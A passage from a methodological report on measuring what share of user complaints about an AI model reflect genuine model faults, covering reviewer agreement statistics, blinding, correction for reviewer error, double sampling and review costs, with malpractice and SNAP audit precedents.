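The same data suggest that missing information matters more than difficult medicine. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous as when there was no uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was in the medical evidence, the odds were about the same as with none. Perhaps physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled but fill in a patient's missing details differently. Training can't supply those details, but it can teach reviewers to answer "cannot tell" instead of guessing. Better logs can recover the details that passed through the developer's systems.

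Disagreements about what the assistant owed the user are the hardest to resolve by training reviewers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used a calibrated eight-factor rubric, but their agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong verdict could matter most.

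In interviews, the reviewers explained their ratings through different clinical philosophies. Some prioritized safety, some keeping the user engaged, and some the user's culture. Another training session would probably have helped them explain these views better without changing their minds.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbots' handling of suicide risk using categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm", with a reliability coefficient of about 0.77. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on criteria for responding to users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinicians helped write those criteria, but the paper leaves using domain experts as raters to future work. Raters without their own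 clinical philosophy may find it easier to follow criteria that others wrote.

The three studies used different responses and scales, so the rubric alone may not explain why their results differ so much. But a specific rule can settle some questions that general principles leave open. If the rubric requires the assistant to ask about safety whenever a user mentions not eating, two reviewers with opposite philosophies can both apply it. The developer has to decide what it wants, and training then passes that decision on.

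Retraining the strictest and most lenient reviewers may not help much. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The physicians could still have differed in their views, because someone who was strict about emergencies and lenient about tone would look average overall. Such reactions to particular cases, along with occasional mistakes, fell into the 81.8% of the variation that was unexplained.

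### Raw agreement, kappa and rare faults

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. They would agree on some cases even if they never opened the conversations, and *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

kappa = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their own overall rate of finding faults but assigned verdicts at random. If the reviewers find faults in shares x and y of the cases, p_e is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

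The table shows two invented pairs of reviewers, each of whom read 100 complaints.

| | Each finds a fault in 50 | Each finds a fault in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both find a fault | 45 | 0 |
| Neither finds a fault | 45 | 90 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

For the first pair, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. For the second pair, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, slightly more than the observed agreement of 0.90, so kappa is −0.005 / 0.095, or about −0.05.

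The second pair agreed on 90 cases but never found the same fault. Kappa alone makes their agreement look no better than chance, while raw agreement makes them look as reliable as the first pair. A developer should publish the counts in the first three rows, which take up little space and are more informative than any one coefficient.

Kappa can also fall when the reviewers are no less accurate. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a formula for how kappa depends on the share of cases that truly have the feature in question. If two reviewers are each right 95% of the time, whether or not a complaint involves a fault, and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of cases in any stratum. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 in a stratum where half the complaints involve a fault and 0.45 where 5% do. So a low kappa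 for complaints about poems doesn't show that the poetry reviewers need retraining.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of cases in which the reviewers find a fault. The reasoning is that reviewers can agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing, and people who guessed often would spread their verdicts more evenly. AC1 therefore assumes little guessing when nearly all the verdicts are the same. This avoids kappa's sharp drop, but it gives 0.89 to a pair who never found the same fault. Such a score would be falsely reassuring for a stratum about medicines, where the developer is looking for rare and dangerous errors.

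*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected if the reviewers' verdicts were pooled and reassigned at random. It can handle any number of reviewers and cases that only some of them read. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, for example by counting "cannot tell" as halfway between the other two verdicts. It doesn't solve the problem of rare faults, as the table shows. Alpha was −0.203 for one factor in Jafari and colleagues' study, so the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict. This can happen when reviewers consistently favour different parts of the scale. The psychiatrists' average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

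A developer can estimate any of these measures from a subset of cases that two people read, but it should choose the subset at random within each stratum. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases would divide physicians. Given one case that had divided the physicians and one that hadn't, their best model would identify the divisive case about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer that gave second readings only to cases that looked contentious would probably miss many real disagreements.

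### What happened when reviewers compared notes

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, measured agreement between two annotators before and after a calibration discussion. They studied tools that trace a language model's error back to the parts of the input that influenced it. The annotators separately classified failures by whether the tools explained them, and then by the pattern the tools revealed. They then discussed what the categories meant, resolved ambiguities and labelled again. Results from both phases are available only for coding tasks.

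| Question | Agreement before (95% interval) | Agreement after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tools explain the failure? | 47.4% of 19 cases (27.3% to 68.3%) | 88.2% of 34 cases (73.4% to 95.3%) |
| Which pattern did it follow? | 58.3% of 12 cases (32.0% to 80.7%) | 83.3% of 24 cases (64.1% to 93.3%) |

The first improvement is probably real, since the intervals don't overlap. The second could easily be luck. The 19 and 34 cases add up to the number of coding failures that Tan and colleagues kept for analysis, which suggests that the second batch was new and therefore a better test than relabelling cases the annotators had already discussed. But no other pair of annotators continued without a discussion, so practice or an easier second batch may have helped.

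The annotators were also explaining failures that a benchmark had already identified, whereas reviewers of complaints must first decide whether anything went wrong. Still, the design is easy to copy. A developer can measure agreement, have the reviewers discuss their differences, and then measure agreement again on cases none of them has seen. Without the first measurement, the developer can't tell whether the discussion helped.

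Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a longer procedure in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* to label 184 failures of systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts had to identify the agent responsible and the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success.

1. The experts divided the logs equally. For each failure, they recorded the agent, the step and the reason, and whether they had any doubt about the answer.
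2. They discussed every doubtful case together. A majority wasn't enough, and they kept going until everyone was persuaded.
3. Each expert then checked another's annotations. If they found a discrepancy, they discussed it and labelled the case again where necessary.

The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations, and the work took them 84.3 hours in total. Asking them to flag doubts in the first round focused the discussion on the cases that needed it. But when an expert was confident and wrong, the annotation reached the third round with only that person's reasoning behind it, and the checker could see the answer. A complaint review would be safer if a second person judged a random share of the confident cases without seeing the first verdict.

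The psychiatrists and psychologists in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) had a task closer to complaint review. They rated more than 1,800 responses to users in serious mental health situations as desirable or undesirable, and agreed in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. That agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if they had rated half the responses undesirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they had rated a fifth undesirable. OpenAI doesn't give the share, so readers can't tell which range is closer.

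The conversations were deliberately difficult, and clinicians would probably agree more often about ordinary ones. The clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Disagreement affects that comparison less than it affects the share of responses judged faulty, because a strict clinician who rates both models is strict about both, while the same strictness directly raises that share.

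### The malpractice files

The closest precedent outside AI is a review of claims against doctors. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) investigated how many American malpractice claims involved no medical error. Earlier studies had judged between 40% and 80% of claims to lack merit, often from few cases or limited records.

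The study randomly sampled 1,452 closed claims from five insurers, taking more from the insurers that handled more. The claims concerned surgery, obstetrics, medication, and missed or delayed diagnoses, which make up about 80% of claims in the United States. The reviewers were qualified physicians, fellows or final-year residents in the relevant field. They had one day of training and a detailed manual, and spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file. One reviewer read each file, and a second reviewer who didn't know the first verdict also read 10% of the files.

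Reviewers considered whether any of 17 human factors had contributed to the injury, then scored from 1 to 6 how strongly the evidence suggested that an error had caused it. A score of 4, meaning that error was more likely than not but a close call, was enough to count as an error. This standard is stricter than the one used for the faulty share because reviewers had to link the error to the injury. Among the 1,404 claims with an injury and a decision about error, 515 (37%) involved no error.

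In the 148 files that two people read, kappa for whether an error had occurred was 0.63 (interval 0.12 to 0.74). It was 0.80 for surgery, 0.76 for medication, 0.56 for obstetrics and 0.42 for diagnosis. Each of these four figures probably rests on a few dozen files, so their order may be partly due to chance. But a low value for diagnosis makes sense, because reviewers have to imagine what a competent doctor would have suspected at the time. Reviewers of complaints face the same difficulty when they compare a reply with what a competent assistant would have written.

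Nearly a quarter of the claims were close calls, with a score of 3 or 4. Without them, kappa rose to 0.80 and the share with no error rose slightly, to 40%. Changing the cut-off would have moved that share further. The reviewers had given 254 of the close calls a 4 and only 85 a 3, so the share with no error would have been about 55% if Studdert and colleagues had required a 5 before counting an error, and 31% if they had accepted a 3. Complaint reviewers could record the same kind of score with almost no extra work, and their report could then show how much the result depends on the cut-off.

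### Ways to settle a split

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle a case. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. The developer can get the same result with less reading by asking a third reviewer only when the first two differ, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. In this example, the first two differ on 18% of complaints, so the average complaint needs 2.18 readings instead of three. The third reviewer shouldn't see the earlier verdicts, so that their vote stays independent.

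Voting works well for careless errors, since two people seldom overlook the same wrong total. But when most of the reviewers lack the same piece of knowledge, the majority can be wrong, as when two editors outvote a pharmacist on a question about medication.

In a discussion, the pharmacist can explain the point about lithium and the editors can change their minds. Discussion also brings out log entries that only one reviewer noticed. But it takes longer, and the most senior or most stubborn reviewer may win for reasons unrelated to the complaint. Reviewers should write down their verdicts and reasons before the discussion begins, so that anyone can later see who changed their verdict and why.

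The developer can also leave the case unsettled and record how the reviewers split. Suppose three reviewers read each of 1,000 complaints. All three find a fault in 250, two find one in 150, one finds one in 100, and none finds one in the remaining 500. By majority vote, 40% of the complaints are faulty. If each complaint counts according to the fraction of reviewers who found a fault, the share is 38.3%. Neither figure shows that the reviewers disagreed on a quarter of the complaints.

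Jafari and colleagues object to settling cases on which reviewers disagree. They describe aggregated ratings as compromises that erase the reviewers' professional philosophies, and they recommend methods that preserve disagreement and learn from it. If one psychiatrist scores a response 1 because it misses a danger and another scores it 5 because it keeps the user talking, the average of 3 matches neither opinion. A discussion that ends in agreement can be worse, because the record then contains no sign that anyone doubted the verdict.

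But much disagreement comes from mistakes rather than different philosophies. If a reviewer missed the €90, keeping that verdict as a minority view would preserve an error in addition. Reviewers are also judging whether the model broke a standard the developer chose, and the developer needs one answer when it decides what to fix. If the reviewers split evenly over whether the assistant should have asked about the eating, the model still has to respond in some way the next time a user mentions it.

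The objection is right about what developers should publish, and the reply is right about how they should handle cases. Reviewers should correct careless mistakes, send cases they lack the knowledge to judge to a specialist, and look for missing logs. If they still disagree about what the assistant should have done for the user, a senior panel should make a rule and apply it to every similar case in the sample. The developer should publish the share of complaints on which reviewers disagreed alongside the share judged faulty, and should report a wider range of uncertainty around the result to reflect those disagreements.

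### Hiding the complaint

Reviewers may all agree and still share a bias. A reviewer who knows that the user complained can tell that the conversation ended badly, and may look harder for a cause. The complaint often includes a possible cause. After reading "it completely ignored my question", a reviewer will notice sentences that stray from the question, but may overlook the same sentences in a conversation that ended well. A reviewer who has read 50 petty complaints may have the opposite bias and stop believing users.

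In the study by Studdert and colleagues, reviewers could see from the files whether the insurer had paid each claim, and there was no practical way to remove that information. The researchers told reviewers to ignore it, but acknowledged that a payment may still have made an error look more likely. Reviewers found errors in 63% of the injuries and insurers had paid 56% of the claims, so the researchers expected any such bias to have inflated the share with no error (37%). They had no blinded reviews with which to test this.

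A complaint review can do better by mixing in conversations without complaints. The comparison sample for the attributable share already supplies them, so this adds little reading. Staff remove the dislike, the report and any label from the support team, then shuffle the two samples together within each topic. To hide complaints made in the chat, they cut the conversation off just before the user's objection, as they do for the attributable share. The mix should be fairly even, because reviewers who know that nine in ten conversations drew a complaint will treat every one as if it did.

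Hiding the complaint can also hide evidence. The user may have pointed out that the contract was from 2019, or that the code deleted the wrong column, and a reviewer might need hours to discover this alone. Reviewers should therefore give two verdicts. They lock in the first before seeing the complaint, then read the complaint and may change their verdict only if they can cite a new fact from it. Comparisons between the two samples should use only the first verdicts, since one sample has no complaints to reveal.

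The developer can check whether the concealment worked by asking reviewers to guess which conversations drew a complaint. With an even mix, they should be right about half the time if nothing else reveals the complaints, or slightly more often because real faults are a clue. The developer can also measure the bias directly by telling a random half of the reviewers that a user complained, without showing them the complaint's text. If these reviewers find a fault in 44% of the complaint conversations and the others find one in 38% of the same conversations, knowing about the complaint has added about six points to the share judged faulty.

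## Correcting the estimate for reviewer error

Reviewers' mistakes cancel out in the estimated share of faulty cases if they miss as many faults as they wrongly report. The two numbers are rarely equal, so mistakes usually bias the estimate as well as making it less precise.

*Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of complaints with a model fault in which reviewers find one. *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of complaints without a model fault in which reviewers find none. In an example separate from the invented month, 286 of 1,000 sampled complaints involve a fault, Se is 0.90 and Sp is 0.80.

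| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find a fault | 257 | 143 | 400 |
| Reviewers find no fault | 29 | 571 | 600 |
| Total | 286 | 714 | 1,000 |

The reviewers report a faulty share of 40%, but the true share is 28.6%. Reading more complaints wouldn't bring them any closer.

The observed share follows from the two error rates:

observed share = true share × Se + (1 − true share) × (1 − Sp)

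*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for AI judges, the observed share is too high when the true share is below (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers, and for the reviewers here the threshold is two-thirds. In a stratum where 5% of complaints involve a fault, these reviewers would report 23.5%, and in one where 90% do, they would report 83%. They would also understate changes, reporting a true rise of ten points as a rise of seven.

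### The correction and what it costs

Solving that equation for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen described for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true share = (observed share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example this is 0.20 / 0.70, or 28.6%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for perfect reviewers and 0 for reviewers who report a fault equally often whether or not one exists. No formula can recover the true fault rate from verdicts of the second kind.

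Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the sampling error. The standard error of the observed 40% is 1.5 points, and that of the corrected share is at least 1.5 / 0.7, or 2.2 points. This minimum applies only if the developer knows Se and Sp exactly. In practice it has to estimate them by giving some of the same complaints to a *reference panel*, a small group of senior reviewers whose joint decision serves as the best available truth. The variance that Lee and colleagues give includes this extra uncertainty:

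variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed share among the n complaints that only ordinary reviewers judged, and t is the corrected share. The panel found no fault in m₀ of its cases and a fault in m₁. Suppose the panel judges 200 of the 1,000 complaints and finds a fault in 57, and p is calculated from the other 800. The standard error of t is then 4.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 37%. More than half of the variance comes from not knowing Sp precisely.

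Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. In this example the correction is clearly worthwhile because it replaces an error of 11 points with a typical error of 4.5. If the true share were close to two-thirds, the raw figure would be nearly right and the correction would mostly add noise.

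The comparison sample needs correcting too. The earlier calculation gave an attributable share of 25%, based on observed shares of 40% for complaints and 20% for conversations without complaints. If Se was 0.90 and Sp was 0.80 in both samples, the corrected share is 28.6% for complaints and zero for conversations without complaints, because false alarms alone would produce the 20% observed there. The attributable share then rises to 28.6%.

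### Separate error rates for each stratum

Reviewers who are good at checking code may miss a dangerous drug interaction, so Se and Sp can differ a great deal between strata. Suppose 60% of the severe complaints about health, money or law involve a fault, and reviewers there have an Se of 0.70 and an Sp of 0.90. They would find a fault in 46% of these complaints. Correcting with those error rates recovers the true 60%, but using the Se of 0.90 and Sp of 0.80 from the earlier example gives 37%.

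The developer should therefore have the panel judge some cases in every stratum, correct each stratum's share separately, and combine the corrected shares using the usual weights.

Reviewers' error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler had AI judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other in maths, and 0.09 and 0.38 in biology. Applying the judge's error rates for one model to both made the worse model look better in one biology comparison, and the interval did not show the mistake. A developer that compares complaints about an old and a new version should have the panel judge cases from both.

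Small strata make this correction difficult. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports corrected shares for AI systems that recommend products and films. For one film catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. The formula gives a negative result whenever the observed share is below 1 − Sp. Setting the result to zero is reasonable, but a negative value usually means that the error rates are too uncertain to use or were measured on a different kind of case.

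At the other extreme, reviewers may find nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check on AI agents that flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The correction could not have recovered those defects at any value of Sp.

The paper also warns against measuring sensitivity (Se) and the observed share on different units. For complaints, Se has to be the share of faulty conversations that reviewers catch, not the share of individual faults, because a reviewer who misses two of the three faults in a conversation still gives the right verdict.

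For small strata of severe complaints, it may be simplest to have the panel read every sampled complaint, which makes the correction unnecessary. Ordinary strata that require similar knowledge to review can share one estimate of the error rates if the cases the panel read show no sign that the rates differ.

### Double sampling

In *double sampling*, ordinary reviewers judge a large sample and the panel judges a random subset of it. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) credits Tenenbein with proposing the scheme in 1970 and considers it for a US farm survey. In 2007, that survey's estimate of the number of farms differed from the agricultural census figure by more than sampling error could explain, partly because the survey had misclassified some land.

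The panel's subset allows a calculation that doesn't use Se or Sp. Suppose ordinary reviewers find a fault in 400 of 1,000 complaints, and a computer picks 200 of the 1,000 for the panel.

1. By chance, the 200 include 90 that ordinary reviewers marked as faulty and 110 that they cleared.
2. The panel finds a fault in 58 of the 90 (64.4%) and in 5 of the 110 (4.5%).
3. Applying these rates to all 1,000 complaints gives 0.40 × 64.4% + 0.60 × 4.5%, or 28.5%.

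The panel's verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 63 out of 200, or 31.5%. That is too high because the panel happened to receive a disproportionate number of the complaints marked as faulty, and the last step corrects for this. If ordinary reviewers also use "cannot tell", the complaints they mark that way form a third group with its own rate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining the two kinds of verdict. Its formulas give these standard errors for the example, with 200 panel verdicts and a true share of 28.6%.

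| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary verdicts, uncorrected | 1.5, around a figure 11 points too high |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4.5 |
| Ordinary share minus its average excess over the panel's | 3.3 |
| Panel's 200 verdicts alone | 3.2 |
| Double sampling, as in the steps above | 2.6 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than using the panel's verdicts alone. Double sampling is more precise than either, though not by a large margin. The panel alone would have to judge 300 complaints to match it, so the 1,000 ordinary verdicts reduce the number of panel verdicts needed by 100.

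The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when the developer has to reuse old panel verdicts. Suppose the true share rises to 50% next month and reviewers remain as accurate as before, so they find a fault in 55% of complaints. The old Se and Sp give the correct share of 50%, but the old confirmation rates give about 37%, because a fault that reviewers find is more likely to be real when faults are more common. Lee and colleagues make this argument for the correction, and it holds as long as reviewers' error rates stay the same. Using a fresh random subset each month avoids that assumption.

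The subset that the panel re-reviews has to be random within each stratum. Cases that the panel has already settled because two reviewers disagreed are unsuitable, since they are the hardest ones and never include a mistake that both reviewers made. As in any re-review, the panel shouldn't see the earlier verdict. The study of recommenders acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict.

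### How food-benefit reviews use two samples

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food, uses double sampling to estimate how much money states pay out in error. Each month, according to the Federal Register (2021), states review a representative sample of households that receive benefits, and another of households whose benefits they denied or stopped. The federal Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) then re-reviews a subsample and uses both sets of findings to calculate the error rates.

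*Federal monitoring*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets a target of 150 re-reviews of households receiving benefits in states with the smallest caseloads and 400 in states with the largest. Reviewers use the household's records and the state's review file, and can also phone the household or investigate in person.

The formula is in eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*:

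corrected average = y + b × (X − x)

For overpayments, y is the average that federal reviewers find in the subsample, x is the state's average for the same cases, and X is the state's average for its full sample. The slope b is how much the federal finding tends to rise for each dollar in the state's finding. Suppose federal reviewers find an average overpayment of $20 where the state found $16, the state's full-sample average is $18, and b is 0.9. The corrected average is $20 + 0.9 × ($18 − $16), or $21.80. If the average benefit is $300, the overpayment rate is about 7.3%. FNS calculates underpayments the same way and adds the two rates. When a state's sample has strata, FNS weights the averages by caseload.

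This calculation is close to the one for complaints, but it uses dollar amounts instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The subsample shows how the two sets of reviewers differ, and the full sample corrects for a subsample that is unrepresentative by chance.

The federal check matters because a state can owe a penalty if its error rate is, with 95% statistical probability, more than 105% of the national rate for a second year in a row. Without the check, a state could improve its chance of avoiding the penalty by overlooking its own mistakes. A developer that reports on its own model has a similar incentive, so it would help if at least some of the panel came from outside the team that trains the model.

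States can appeal individual findings to an arbitrator who took no part in the re-review. Complaint reviews could use the same process, because a panel can also overlook a log entry. But if only one side can appeal, the corrections will mostly favour that side, so it would be safer to also have someone recheck a small random sample of the panel's verdicts.

SNAP's adjustment for incomplete samples is less worth copying. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, FNS raises its overpayment rate by 2 × (1 − C) × S, where C is the fraction completed and S is the standard error, and does the same for underpayments. A state that completed 90% with a standard error of one point would have 0.2 points added, but the missing 10% could easily contain more error than that.

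### Estimating accuracy without a reference panel

Sometimes there is no panel, or its members can't agree. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from medical records when the patient's true answer isn't available. The method requires several verdicts on each case.

1. Take the majority verdict on each complaint as a first guess at the truth.
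2. Calculate each reviewer's Se and Sp against that guess, along with the overall faulty share.
3. Use those figures to calculate the probability that each complaint involves a fault, giving more weight to more accurate reviewers.
4. Recalculate Se, Sp and the faulty share from those probabilities, and repeat until the results stop changing.

Suppose the current estimate of the faulty share is 30%. One reviewer with an Se and Sp of 0.90 finds a fault in a complaint. Two others, each with an Se of 0.60 and an Sp of 0.70, find none. The odds of a fault are

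(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.40 / 0.70)² ≈ 1.26

which is a probability of 56%. The majority verdict would have been no fault.

Two reviewers provide too little information to estimate the model. Their verdicts can combine in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the faulty share. Three reviewers give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

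The method assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another, given whether the complaint involves a fault. Shared misconceptions violate this assumption. Suppose 30% of complaints involve faults that each reviewer catches nine times in ten, and another 10% involve a drug interaction that no reviewer knows about. Reviewers judge the answers in that 10% as they would sound ones, so the model estimates a faulty share of 30% and a sensitivity of 0.90, when the true figures are 40% and less than 0.70. The problem can't be detected from the verdicts, and adding reviewers with the same training would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

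Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found shared errors of this kind among nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On one set of 1,000 items, the Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% and a simple majority vote on 72.0%. On a different kind of item, Dawid–Skene did slightly better, at 89.5% against 88.7%. The judges were unanimous on 319 items in the first set, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

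Kohli measures the overlap with a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli's estimates for groups of ten people ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. People therefore seem to overlap less than AI judges do, but even their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of heads implies. These estimates come from pooled labels rather than from tracking individuals, so they are rough.

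Even if reviewers' errors were independent, the Dawid–Skene model couldn't distinguish a minority opinion from a mistake. If four reviewers think the assistant should ask about a user's eating and two think it should just write the message, the model will probably give the two lower accuracy estimates. Dawid–Skene is most useful for spotting careless reviewers and complaints that deserve another look. For the published share, a small panel with the right expertise is safer. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted cases to reveal shared mistakes.

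### Why more cases don't cancel out leniency

Without a panel's correction, the estimate also depends on which reviewers are chosen. Suppose six reviewers each read a random sixth of 1,000 complaints and find 30% of them faulty on average. Suppose also that reviewers vary in leniency, so that if every potential reviewer read all the complaints, the shares they found faulty would have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

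The average leniency of six reviewers then has a standard error of 6 / √6, or about 2.4 points. The sampling error for 1,000 complaints is 1.45 points, as before. Independent errors combine through their squares:

√(2.45² + 1.45²) ≈ 2.8 points

| Reviewers | Complaints read | Total standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2.7 |
| 6 | All 100,000 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 2.3 |

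Doubling the number of complaints barely improves the estimate, because the same six reviewers apply the same leniency to the new ones. Dividing the original 1,000 complaints among 12 reviewers improves it more than having six reviewers read all 100,000.

A 6-point spread in reviewer leniency is easy to overlook in individual verdicts because it accounts for less than 2% of their variation, slightly below the 2.4% that Borgohain and Mariathas attributed to the identity of the physician. The other variation mostly averages out over 1,000 complaints, but differences in leniency average out only as the number of reviewers grows.

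The developer can estimate the spread in leniency if it assigns complaints to reviewers at random. In the example, each reviewer reads about 167 complaints, so chance alone would make their shares differ with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the observed standard deviation is 7 points, the part due to leniency is √(7² − 3.5²), or about 6 points. With only six reviewers, this is a rough estimate. If each reviewer handles a different topic, the developer can't distinguish differences in leniency from differences between topics.

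Reviewers' leniency matters less in a comparison between two months if the same people review both and their standards don't change. It stops mattering if the panel judges a random subset of every reviewer's cases, because the correction then removes the reviewers' average leniency along with their other errors. The correction doesn't remove the panel's own leniency, so another panel might find a share three points higher, and reviewing more complaints would not reduce that difference.

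### A model report

The last decision is how to treat the cases even the panel couldn't settle. In the double-sampling example, suppose the panel answered "cannot tell" for 12 of its 200 complaints, six in each group, and the calculation counted them as no fault. Counting all 12 as faults instead raises the confirmation rates to 64 out of 90 and 11 out of 110, and the corrected share to 34.4%. Unlike the SNAP adjustment, these two results show how much the undecided cases could change the estimate.

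The report should also give results under a strict rubric, which counts close calls as faults, and a lenient one, which counts only clear failings. Both can be calculated from scores like those the malpractice reviewers gave. The two rubric results below are invented, and the other figures come from the example.

| Result | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Corrected faulty share | 28.5% |
| 95% interval | 23% to 34% |
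| Strict rubric | 36% |
| Lenient rubric | 22% |
| Every "cannot tell" counted as no fault | 28.5% |
| Every "cannot tell" counted as a fault | 34.4% |
| Ordinary reviewers' share before correction | 40% |

The interval accounts for chance in drawing both the complaints and the panel's cases. With several strata, the developer can calculate it by redrawing the data, as Nguyen and colleagues did. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a Rogan–Gladen correction, redrawing the sensitivity and specificity as well as the papers under study, so the interval includes the uncertainty in all three.

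The interval doesn't account for uncertainty from the undecided cases or the choice of rubric. If the report needs one range that allows for both chance and the undecided cases, it can use the bottom of the interval for 28.5% and the top of the interval for 34.4%, which is about 23% to 40%. The rubric results belong on separate lines because they concern a different question, namely what the developer expects of its model. Beneath the table, the report should give Se, Sp and the number of panel cases for each stratum so that readers can redo the correction.

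## What a label costs and how to spend the budget

An hour with a pharmacist costs more than an hour with an editor, and developers usually have a set budget rather than a set number of reviews. They could spend it on reviewing more complaints, second readings, better-paid reviewers or an AI judge.

### What goes into the price of a verdict

Few organisations publish what they pay for expert review. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) timed professionals grading reports, spreadsheets and other work by people and AI models. Grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average, or about $47 an hour. They based the cost on median wages and acknowledge that people this experienced probably cost more.

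Complaints should usually be quicker to judge than GDPval work, because the GDPval tasks take a professional nearly seven hours to do. Zhang and colleagues' experts needed about 27 minutes for each failed agent run, and the malpractice reviewers needed 1.6 hours for each file. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) notes that GDPval's time and cost estimates assume perfect review. The $86 therefore covers one verdict but not the work of checking it.

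The prices in this table are illustrative, as are all the later ones based on them.

| Cost | Ordinary reviewer | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving and anonymising the case | $10 | $20 |
| Reading it | $25 (30 minutes at $50 an hour) | $125 (an hour) |
| Training, spread over a month's verdicts | $5 | $15 |
| Total for one verdict | $40 | $160 |

Software can do much of the retrieval and anonymising. For UXBench, Hong and colleagues removed personal details with fixed rules and a language model on their own servers. Someone should still check the severe cases, because a story about a rare illness in a small town can identify a person without naming them. Software can also remove too much. If it deletes every date, a reviewer can't tell whether a train timetable was current.

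The training cost per verdict depends on how long a reviewer stays. Sixteen paid hours of training at $50 an hour cost $800. That adds about $5 per verdict if the reviewer leaves after 167 complaints, or about 40 cents if they stay a year and review about 2,000.

A second reading by another ordinary reviewer costs $30, since nobody has to retrieve the case again.

### Dividing the money when costs differ

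Neyman allocation in its usual form ignores differences in cost. If a review in stratum h costs c_h, the rule becomes

n_h proportional to W_h × S_h / √c_h

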